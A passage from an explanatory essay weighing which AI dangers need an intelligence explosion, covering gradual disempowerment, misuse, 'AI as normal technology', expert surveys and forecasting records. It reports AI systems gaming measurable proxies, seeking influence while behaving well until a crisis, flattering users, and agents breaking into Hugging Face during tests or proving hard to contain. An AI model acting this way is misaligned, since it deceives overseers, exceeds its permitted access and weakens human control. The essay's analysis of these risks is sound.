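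Kurzweil expects a good outcome for a different reason. If people merge with AI, superintelligence will be an extension of them rather than a rival. But on his own timetable, AI matches people years before the merger is complete, so the machines may be far ahead for part of that time. An explosion would fit even more progress into those years. Chan and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that AI could help develop devices that connect brains to computers sooner. These devices would still need surgery and long medical trials, so they are a poor safeguard against a change that takes months.

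Finally, new capabilities may spread quickly enough to preserve the balance of power. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models were only four months behind the best closed ones. If the gap stayed that short through an explosion, no government or company could keep a decisive advantage for long. But open models would also give dangerous abilities to anyone who wanted them, so openness helps most in fields where defence is easier than attack. Software may be one of these fields, since a company can use AI to search its code for flaws before an attacker sees it.

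## Checking which dangers remain without an explosion

AI can become very capable even if its progress never accelerates by itself. Companies may keep adding researchers and chips, and AI may keep helping with the research, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cancels out AI's help. Thorstad thinks doubt about the singularity hypothesis weakens the best-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He is right about that argument, but most other dangers depend on how capable AI becomes and what people let it do, so they would remain without an explosion.

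### What Thorstad's conclusion covers

In the argument, which Thorstad attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, an intelligence explosion puts one project so far ahead that its AI becomes a "singleton", the only decision-maker at the global level, with mental abilities nobody can match. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence then give reasons to fear what the AI would do with its position.

Those two theses are about goals, so they are equally plausible whether progress is fast or slow. The explosion supports the rest of the argument, that one AI would become dominant and would be powerful enough to destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad welcomes attempts to argue for existential risk without an explosion, such as Carlsmith's, but thinks that anyone making such an argument has more to prove.

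Slower progress gives rival projects time to compete and people time to learn about AI and react, so a single AI is less likely to dominate the world. This would make the world safer, but people could still lose control to many systems at once. If a thousand banks, ministries and armies run copies of the same three models, a bad goal that one model's developers missed could end up in hundreds of institutions.

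A less powerful AI would also have a harder time causing an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument relies on ordinary powers, such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons, instead of superhuman mental ones. Thorstad answers that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so showing that AI could crash markets or misfire weapons isn't enough to establish an existential threat. This is a good reply to a claim about extinction, but a nuclear war would still be a terrible disaster. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib argues that AI systems may not want to improve themselves. He thinks this should lower estimates of existential risk, but he still puts the possible dangers of AI without self-improvement on the order of nuclear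 war or pandemics.

Thorstad's last point is that safety research may not be urgent. If powerful AI is far off, today's research may be useless for it, just as safety methods for the logic-based programs of the 1980s would be useless for neural networks. Later generations will also know more and have more money to spend on the problem. How far off powerful AI is depends on the ordinary pace of progress, which is fast. If software efficiency triples every year, it grows about 59,000-fold in ten years, even if the rate never rises. Efficiency isn't the same as intelligence, but the results so far are hard to reconcile with a distant threat. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

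Some people who doubt the explosion still expect extraordinary AI. The economics writer Noah Smith published Naam's sceptical essay on his blog in September 2026, and in his introduction he described himself as agnostic about the singularity. But he doubted that the debate mattered much in practice, because AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He wrote that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), he says he increasingly doubts that AI safety discussions should centre on self-improvement.

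Smith's forecast could be wrong. Williams, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks AI may turn out more uneven and less powerful than enthusiasts expect. But Williams points out that the best sceptical arguments are about speed and scale, and don't show that AI is heading in a different direction.

The forum post *Why are we worried about ASI if current techniques will not ...* calls this move from fast dangers to slow ones a "bait and switch". It argues that when someone questions the explosion, people who worry about AI fall back on a list of small problems, much like those of other technologies, which society can handle in normal ways. Whether that complaint is fair depends on how the slower dangers work.

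### Decisions that follow the wrong measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long expected a gradual takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his forecast in terms of the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He reasons partly that shortly before people can build something impressive, they can usually build a slightly worse version that is already useful.

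"Gradual" here still means fast growth, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. But Christiano's account of what could go wrong doesn't depend on these figures. *Alignment is not all you need* cites his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* for the point that people can lose control of AI gradually as well as quickly.

In the gradual version, the danger comes from training AI on things developers can measure, such as profit, user ratings or the number of reported crimes. People want things that are harder to measure, such as useful products, good advice or safe streets. At first, improving the measurements also helps people get what they want. For example, a police force that uses AI to reduce reported burglaries will probably prevent some burglaries. But if a million dollars could either prevent 100 burglaries or persuade 1,000 victims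 not to report theirs, a system trained only to reduce reports would spend it on persuading the victims.

People have long corrected bad measures, as when inspectors change a test because schools are teaching to it. Christiano worries that this correction will stop working as AI takes over more decisions. The systems that distort a measure may also supply the information people would need to notice the distortion, and a company that gives up a profitable measure may lose out to one that doesn't. Eventually people may no longer understand the economy well enough to steer it.

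His quicker version adds systems that have learned to seek influence. They behave well while that serves them. Then, in a crisis such as a war or a large cyberattack, many of them fail together, and people depend on them too much to turn them off.

Small examples of the gradual version already exist. Chatbots learn to flatter because people tend to rate flattering answers highly, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, mention that the resulting harm to some users surprised most observers. However, developers noticed the problem and can change the training. Christiano's mechanism is therefore a good reason to expect serious mistakes in areas where results are hard to check. A permanent loss of control would also require people to fail to correct those mistakes over several decades, which is much harder to show.

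### Institutions that no longer need people

*Systemic Risks*, a chapter in a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes dangers that come from the combined effect of many AI systems on markets, politics and culture, even if no single system misbehaves. It draws on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people bargaining power beyond their votes, since they can strike, resign or refuse to fight. If AI does the work more cheaply, institutions gradually stop needing people, and that power disappears.

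Each step can be sensible. A company replaces its accountants with AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry replaces its clerks because the service gets faster. If AI took over 3% of the remaining human work every year, it would be doing half of today's human work after 23 years, but no single year would look like a crisis. The changes can also reinforce one another. Companies with few employees can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them. CeSIA gives the example of recommendation systems, which influence what people see and thereby affect culture, politics and eventually the rules for AI.

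This could matter even in a democracy because of taxes. A government that relies on income tax loses money when its citizens are sick, badly educated or on strike, but one that gets nearly all its revenue from a few AI companies depends on keeping those companies satisfied instead. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because several of their governments pay little attention to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people also have a lot of political influence in most democracies without doing any paid work.

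So institutions don't automatically stop serving people whose labour they no longer need. The argument depends on whether voting and legal rights would keep their force for generations after people had lost the power to withhold their work. Nobody has good evidence about that, because no society has been in this position. The argument also assumes AI that can do almost all work, including physical work, but it applies whether AI gets there through an explosion or through thirty years of steady improvement. Steady improvement would give people more time to respond but fewer obvious moments to do so.

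### Misuse in biology and cyberattack

A person with bad goals can misuse AI even if there is no explosion and the AI itself has no bad goals. According to CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, a more powerful technology widens the area over which one person can do harm.

How much AI raises the risk of a biological attack depends on what else stops an attacker. Suppose someone who wants to release a virus has to find the right information, buy the materials, get access to equipment and learn the practical skills, and that each obstacle stops nine out of ten people who reach it. Then one in 10,000 succeeds. If AI removes the information obstacle completely, one in 1,000 succeeds. If AI also removes the skills obstacle by teaching beginners laboratory work, one in 100 succeeds.

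The same arithmetic applies to defence. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders well enough to stop nine out of ten of the remaining attackers, the risk falls tenfold again. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend such screening in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also recommend tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

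Kapoor and Narayanan find the history of cyberattacks reassuring. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping and search sites. Society responded with better software, automatic testing and rewards for people who report flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. Tools that search for flaws on a scale no human could match have been free for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers because defenders know their own systems better.

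AI may upset that balance again. According to Williams, it found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan expect real risk for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have little capacity to defend themselves. They think keeping the best models secret gains only a few months, because openly available models catch up quickly, and they want governments to use that time to strengthen defences.

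Misuse is therefore the clearest serious danger without an explosion. It needs only modest further progress, and people who are relaxed about superintelligence take it seriously. If AI improves steadily, defenders have a reasonable chance of keeping up, provided someone pays for the defences. The bait-and-switch complaint is right that the remedies are normal, but a deliberately released virus could kill millions of people if nobody put them in place in time.

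### Wealth and power in a few hands

Thorstad discusses how the singularity hypothesis would affect economic power. According to leading theories of growth, rapid progress in AI would make the whole economy grow explosively. Unless governments intervened, a few technology companies would soon control most of it, and people competing with AI for jobs might be unable to earn enough to live on. Some researchers have proposed windfall clauses, which would bind companies to share profits above a certain level. Thorstad thinks these clauses are still important if AI develops more slowly, but less urgent.

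That seems right about urgency, but steady growth can also concentrate wealth. Suppose a group of AI companies earns 1% of all income, and its income grows by a constant 30% a year while everyone else's grows by a constant 3%. After ten years the group earns about 9% of the total, and after twenty years about half. Few companies sustain 30% growth for that long, and competition between AI companies could lower prices and pass most of the gains to customers. The result depends on how many firms can build the best AI, who owns them, and how governments tax them.

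The political danger also remains without an explosion, because a ruler can automate the army and the police slowly. But slower progress keeps rival companies and states closer in capability, so they can still restrain one another, and it gives courts and parliaments time to limit what a government may automate.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the fullest case that none of this calls for alarm. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly and under human direction. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and think controlling it requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

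Much of their case concerns the delay between a new ability and its effects. Someone has to turn a better AI method into a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and trained workers differently. The program AlphaZero learned superhuman chess within hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because a car can't learn by crashing thousands of times. Where mistakes have serious consequences, people extend a system's use only as fast as they gain evidence that it is reliable.

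Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we should fear power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People have always used tools to increase their power, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. A person can add nothing to a chess program's play, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to be like that. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

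Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but a capable system still has to gain power before people lose control of it. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume they can't stop it from gaining power, so they try to give it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power, and they expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

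If they are right, even an explosion in AI research might not be a disaster. They argue that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of laboratory progress isn't directly relevant. A system can't remove an external limit, such as a law or a missing permission, just by improving its own design. Their case therefore supports the hardest position to defend, that AI is neither about to explode nor a catastrophic threat. But they don't claim that AI is harmless, and in their 2025 guide they call it a more serious challenge for institutions because its social effects are so hard to predict.

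### Where the case for normality is weakest

Slow average adoption offers little protection if a few users adopt AI quickly and carelessly. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. AI companies also adopt AI quickly, as Anthropic has done with AI-written code.

Development and deployment are also harder to separate than they seem. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, before any customer was involved. One could call internal use a kind of deployment, but the most capable systems run internally first, where many of the external limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, such as customers and regulators, are absent.

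Slow adoption doesn't answer the argument about gradual disempowerment either, because that argument allows for decades of change. People keep control only if institutions involve them in enough decisions, and competition may push institutions to leave them out. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project (the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*) disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that control is enough without alignment. The journalist Derek Thompson calls Narayanan and Kapoor's essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI, but asks what happens if it is wrong. He accepts its view of the economy, and is much more worried about dangers that even AI developers don't foresee.

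In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July, Narayanan (2026) says his normal technology framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In a note that September, he wrote that he expects people to remain a bottleneck even after AI can do every well-defined task, because the work between tasks is hard to specify. He considers this bottleneck good because it gives people regular opportunities for oversight. A fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, could remove those opportunities, and he suggests regulating that loop directly.

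Full automation could remove people from the process without causing an explosion. So even without an explosion, the conditions under which Narayanan expects people to stay in control might not hold.

The case that AI is a normal technology is a strong argument against the idea that a laboratory breakthrough will put everyone out of work within months. It is a weaker reason to expect people to keep control for decades, because it depends on choices that companies and governments haven't made yet.

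### Distraction and marketing

Another reason given for dismissing the threat is that talk of a singularity is itself harmful. Thorstad quotes a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that made this complaint before ChatGPT existed, lamenting a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research" and overlook other challenges. Thorstad lists bias, a lack of transparency and damage to labour markets as problems with better evidence behind them.

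More recent critics suspect a commercial motive. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom, and discusses METR's assessment of Anthropic alongside the company's share offering. The assessment came out about two weeks before the shares were due to start trading, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors would pay more for a company whose product is about to improve itself.

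Companies' commercial motives are a good reason to be careful with figures they choose to publish, such as counts of code, but a poor reason to reject the hypothesis, because a claim can be both profitable and true. Ord and many other people who take an explosion seriously have no shares to sell. People with a commercial motive can also be sincere. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who saw some marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account of self-improvement.

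Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, published in 2025. People who read headlines about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which continued to concern them more. The experiments provide good evidence about the public's short-term attention, but little evidence about effects on money or legislators' time, which are more limited than the capacity to worry.

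There is some evidence that the singularity hypothesis has drawn money away from other problems. Thorstad says it helped shift the effective altruism movement's donations, which are meant to do the most good per dollar, away from global health and development. But that money would otherwise have gone mostly to fighting poverty and disease, not biased algorithms.

Many policies would serve both groups. Kapoor and Narayanan note that both sides of their debate support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on these when they wrote. They blame the government's general difficulty in making policy, which would also delay laws on present harms. People can support laws on misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage whatever they think of the singularity. On Jotwell, a site where law professors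 discuss new scholarship, a review of Kapoor and Narayanan's work points out that their case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to such laws.

### Which dangers need an explosion

In the table, "makes it worse" means the danger exists with steady progress, but an explosion would make it more likely or more severe.

| Danger | Role of an explosion | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One AI or project quickly dominates the world | Necessary, unless one project already has a huge lead | With steady progress, rivals stay close enough to resist |
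| People lose oversight of AI research | Makes it worse | Full automation is enough, but faster progress leaves less time to find mistakes |
| Many misaligned systems gain power | Makes it worse | Bad goals don't depend on speed, but the time to detect them does |
| Decisions follow the wrong measure | Makes it worse | People can correct bad measures if they have time to notice them |
| Institutions stop needing people | Makes it worse | AI that can do most work is enough, however slowly it arrives |
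| Biological attack | Makes it worse | New abilities could spread before screening and vaccines are ready |
| Cyberattack | Makes it worse | Hospitals and small agencies already install repairs too slowly |
| Wealth and power in a few hands | Makes it worse | Steady growth can concentrate both, but an explosion also turns small leads into large ones |
| Bias, deepfakes and harm from flattering chatbots | Makes no difference to the harm already happening | Existing systems cause it |

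## Weighing expert opinion and forecasts

Few readers can check an estimate of *r* or METR's analysis of Anthropic's data, so most have to trust somebody. Nobody is an expert on intelligence explosions, because none has ever happened, but some people are experts on parts of the question. Engineers at AI companies know best what the latest systems can do. Economists who study research know how quickly ideas have become harder to find in other fields, and biologists know what stops people from making dangerous viruses. It makes sense to defer to each group on its own subject, but much less sense to defer to anyone's estimate of the overall probability of an explosion, since that person knows most of the parts only second-hand.

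### Polls of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts and its collaborators have polled published machine-learning researchers since 2016. The first survey received replies from 352 people who had published at two leading conferences. The pollsters asked some of them to judge the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

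Other respondents estimated how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after human-level AI. The median answer was a 20% chance within two years and 80% within thirty. Both questions were about technology in general, so someone who expects AI to improve very fast while factories and medical trials slow everything else could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

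AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put nearly the same questions to a much larger sample. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) analysed the replies of 2,778 authors, about 15% of those contacted. A small majority of those who judged the intelligence explosion argument gave it at least an even chance of being right. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

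Wording had a much larger effect on the dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the second milestone can hardly come 69 years after the first. Many respondents had probably not thought much about the question before the survey.

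The latest poll in this series reached over 1,000 authors in December 2024 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Their median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. The authors' 2024 beliefs about AI are therefore a poor guide to what they believe now.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey about policy, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They might favour this because they expect an intelligence explosion, because they fear cyberattacks in the next year, or because they think the companies are careless. The result is evidence that researchers consider the threat serious, but it provides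 little evidence about whether an explosion is likely.

### Twenty-five interviews

Interviews are better than polls for finding out why people disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked for other businesses or non-profits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI faster and faster, until the process sustains itself without people.

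Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk worse. Yet in 16 interviews, researchers doubted that growth would be explosive because of technical limits such as a shortage of computing power, so at least 11 of the 25 must have held both views. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

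Most company researchers saw a clear path from today's coding assistants to automated research through many small improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought AI would first need a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance.

The participants offered explanations for this split. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen arguments that progress would stop turn out to be false. Company staff also regularly discuss self-improvement, and their managers encourage them to. Academics said that their profession rewards criticism and that their colleagues remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said that anyone in academia who raises the subject risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". The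 split may also be partly regional. A professor from China said that Chinese companies focus on applications and that people there mostly think an explosion is years away.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 (14%) took part. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations and personal contacts, some from a training programme in AI safety. People who find the subject silly were probably less willing to spend an hour on it. If only a third of the 157 who did not take part shared the majority's worry, about 40% of everyone invited would be worried, compared with 80% of participants. Field and colleagues don't claim to measure a consensus, and their study is much more useful for the reasons it records than for its percentages.

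### The warning of September 2026

On September 28, 2026, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the paper by Chan and colleagues that warns of an intelligence explosion. The paper made news because of who had signed it. Besides Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Stan names Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Dawn Song, a professor at Berkeley and Meta's vice president of AI research. Other signatories include Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and the economist Anton Korinek.

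They agreed that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and that governments should prepare before it starts. Chan and colleagues want auditors inside the leading companies, compulsory reports on how much of the research is done by AI, and ways to slow the process or shut down dangerous experiments. They also cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

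*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the pioneers call such an explosion far from certain. Limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it.

The warning carries some weight because scientists from rival companies asked governments to put auditors inside their own employers, a request with no obvious commercial benefit. The signatures are good evidence that an explosion deserves attention but weak evidence about its probability, because people can sign a statement that something may happen while holding very different views of how likely it is. One signatory might put the chance at 5% and think that high enough to justify preparing, while another might put it at 80%.

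In a post on October 3, reported in Chinese by 董 in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote that the idea is old but that many leading researchers have only recently come to think it could happen soon. Narayanan drew a more cautious conclusion from some of the same evidence. Commenting on Anthropic's figures for the share of research that AI leads, he objected that people were treating delegated tasks, automated processes, faster progress and an intelligence explosion as if each implied the next. By November, according to Smith, almost every discussion of AI safety he came across in San Francisco was about self-improvement and whether to slow down because of it.

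On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been hard to contain or control. Some employees thought this could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

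"Many" employees may still be a small share of the staff at companies this size. But they have worked with models that outsiders cannot examine, so their accounts of how those models behave deserve a good deal of trust. Their fear is about systems that already exist, and it would be just as reasonable even if progress never accelerated again.

### Where people stand

In the table, a "serious" threat means a possible catastrophe that calls for more than ordinary regulation. The bottom row is for people who leave the first question open or think it is the wrong one to ask.

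| | Threat serious | Threat not serious |
|---|---|---|
| **Explosion likely** | **Yudkowsky, 2008:** a small improvement in a mind's design can have enormous effects, so one AI could leave the world behind. **MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025:** AI could drive a century of progress in a few years, forcing decisions that are hard to reverse. | **Kurzweil, 2005:** people will merge with AI, so superintelligence will be part of them and not a rival. |
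| **Explosion unlikely** | **Salib, 2026:** AI systems may not want to improve themselves, but could still cause harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic. | **Thorstad, 2024:** ideas get harder to find and growth meets bottlenecks, so the usual case for an existential catastrophe fails. **Narayanan, 2026:** people will remain a bottleneck in research, and that helps them stay in control. |
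| **First question left open** | **Chan and colleagues, 2026:** an explosion is uncertain, but there may be no time to act once it starts. **Smith, 2026:** AI will probably become strongly superhuman with or without one. | – |

The cell for people who expect an explosion but don't fear it is the hardest to fill. Kurzweil fits it only loosely, because the singularity he predicts takes decades and he doesn't deny that technology has dangers. Narayanan's placement is also conditional, because he makes an exception for a fully closed loop of self-improvement.

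In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together experts who disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was. Some regarded AI's role in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. CSET did not settle the disagreement, but concluded that the possibility of an explosion justifies preparing now.

Other writers argue mainly about speed, so the table omits them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects superintelligence by 2030, which he calls "a wild claim". He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from poor to superhuman within a few years. Smith summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further step costs more. They conclude that ideas are probably getting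 harder to find.

### Who has been right so far

Todd checked how forecasts made over the previous 18 months had turned out. Many came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events). Todd is on the panel and was more optimistic about AI's progress than most other members.

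| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
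| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests adjusting the leaders' forecasts, because whatever they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen. Progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone, including Todd, who had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027.

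Some forecasters did expect faster progress than occurred. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the AI Futures Project described a takeoff to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, a rate at which a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in yearly revenue by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

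The most famous predictions have done worse than Todd's review suggests. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an anonymous scorecard of eleven of the most prominent public claims about AI. By September, five had reached their deadlines, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

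Five predictions are a very small sample, and a list of the loudest claims will naturally include many reckless ones. Whether a prediction counts as a miss can also depend heavily on its deadline. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. AI reached that share at Anthropic itself by September 2026, so for that one company he was off by less than a year. Hinton's miss is a better warning, because it shows that a scientist can lay the foundations of a technology and still be badly wrong about how soon it will replace a profession.

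### Forecasting something that has never happened

Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, but this is weaker evidence for an explosion than it looks, because the five misses in Todd's table share a cause. AI progress sped up around 2024, and forecasters could not yet tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd's numbers were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who correctly guessed that the faster trend would continue got most of the questions right.

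That guess required no opinion about an intelligence explosion. Two forecasters could both have expected METR's time horizon to keep doubling every four months through 2026, even if one thought the doubling time would shrink once AI does all the research and the other thought it would grow because chips would run short. They would make the same forecasts for 2026 and earn the same score, but their forecasts for 2028 would be very different.

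Forecasters become good by answering many similar questions and learning from their mistakes, which works for elections, revenue and benchmark scores. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that we don't yet know how their accuracy declines on unusual ones. Conditional questions are one unusual kind, and forecasting an intelligence explosion involves such a question: how fast would progress be if AI did all the research and the stock of chips stayed fixed? Nobody can score an answer until that condition holds, and by then it may be too late for the score to be useful.

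The forecasting record weakens the argument that the threat can be dismissed because sober forecasters think powerful AI is far away. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives forecasts of when AI will beat all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Forecasters who have recently predicted progress too late may well be doing so again, but nobody knows by how much. The 2024 survey's median on famous mathematics problems was 28 years too late, whereas the superforecasters' revenue forecast was only about half a year late.

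Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by now, and so far they have been right. They underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve, though, so a forecaster can be reliable about AI's economic effects and not about its capabilities.

### Money, selection and access

Staff at AI companies have the best evidence, but also a financial reason to exaggerate. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute advised readers in March 2025 to be skeptical of insiders' predictions. It added that Hinton and Bengio, who do not run AI companies, also thought superintelligence was possible in as little as five years. The institute is not neutral either, since it campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI.

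Self-selection is probably a larger source of bias than money. Some participants told Field and colleagues that academics who believe strongly in rapid progress tend to leave for the companies. Suppose that 20% of academics expect an explosion, and that they are four times as likely as the others to take a company job. Half of the academics the companies hire will then expect an explosion, even if nobody changes their mind or says anything insincere. Agreement among company staff may therefore reflect who applied for the jobs as well as what they saw there.

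People who study the risks are also self-selected. Someone who thinks AI takeover is a fantasy will rarely spend a career on it, so most specialists believed in the danger before they became specialists. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it makes a count of worried specialists almost worthless as evidence. It also makes a detailed case from someone like Thorstad, who studied a hypothesis he rejects, unusually valuable.

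Academics face less commercial pressure, but they usually can't see unreleased models or the companies' internal data, and few have enough chips to repeat the most important experiments. A sceptic who is independent of the companies may therefore be out of date. Academics also have an incentive to be sceptical, because taking an intelligence explosion seriously may lose them funding or the respect of colleagues, while excessive scepticism carries little risk.

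The number of experts on either side also matters less when they all rely on the same source. The September warning has twenty-two signatures, but it uses Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research AI leads. Todd's forecast of full automation and Narayanan's reply use the same estimate, so any error in it affects all three.

Statements that go against a speaker's interests or earlier views are more informative. Pachocki and Clark asked for outside auditors, Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and Lifland and Kokotajlo published a low mark for their own scenario. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence still. Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A pause loses a company time against its rivals, so it is stronger evidence of real concern than signing a warning, which requires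 no sacrifice.

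## Reaching a judgement while the hypothesis stays uncertain

Experts may still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is when one begins. But a person can be unsure about the explosion and still have a definite view of the threat, because AI could also cause a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion.

### Combining the two questions

The overall chance of a catastrophe from AI is:

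P(explosion) × P(catastrophe given explosion) + P(no explosion) × P(catastrophe given none)

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose Anna gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance. She thinks a catastrophe would have a 20% chance if the explosion happened and a 3% chance if it didn't, so her total chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3% = 4.7%. Ben agrees except that he puts the chance of catastrophe without an explosion at 0.1%, so his total is 2.09%.

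| Chance of an explosion | Anna's total (3% without one) | Ben's total (0.1% without one) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 2.09% |
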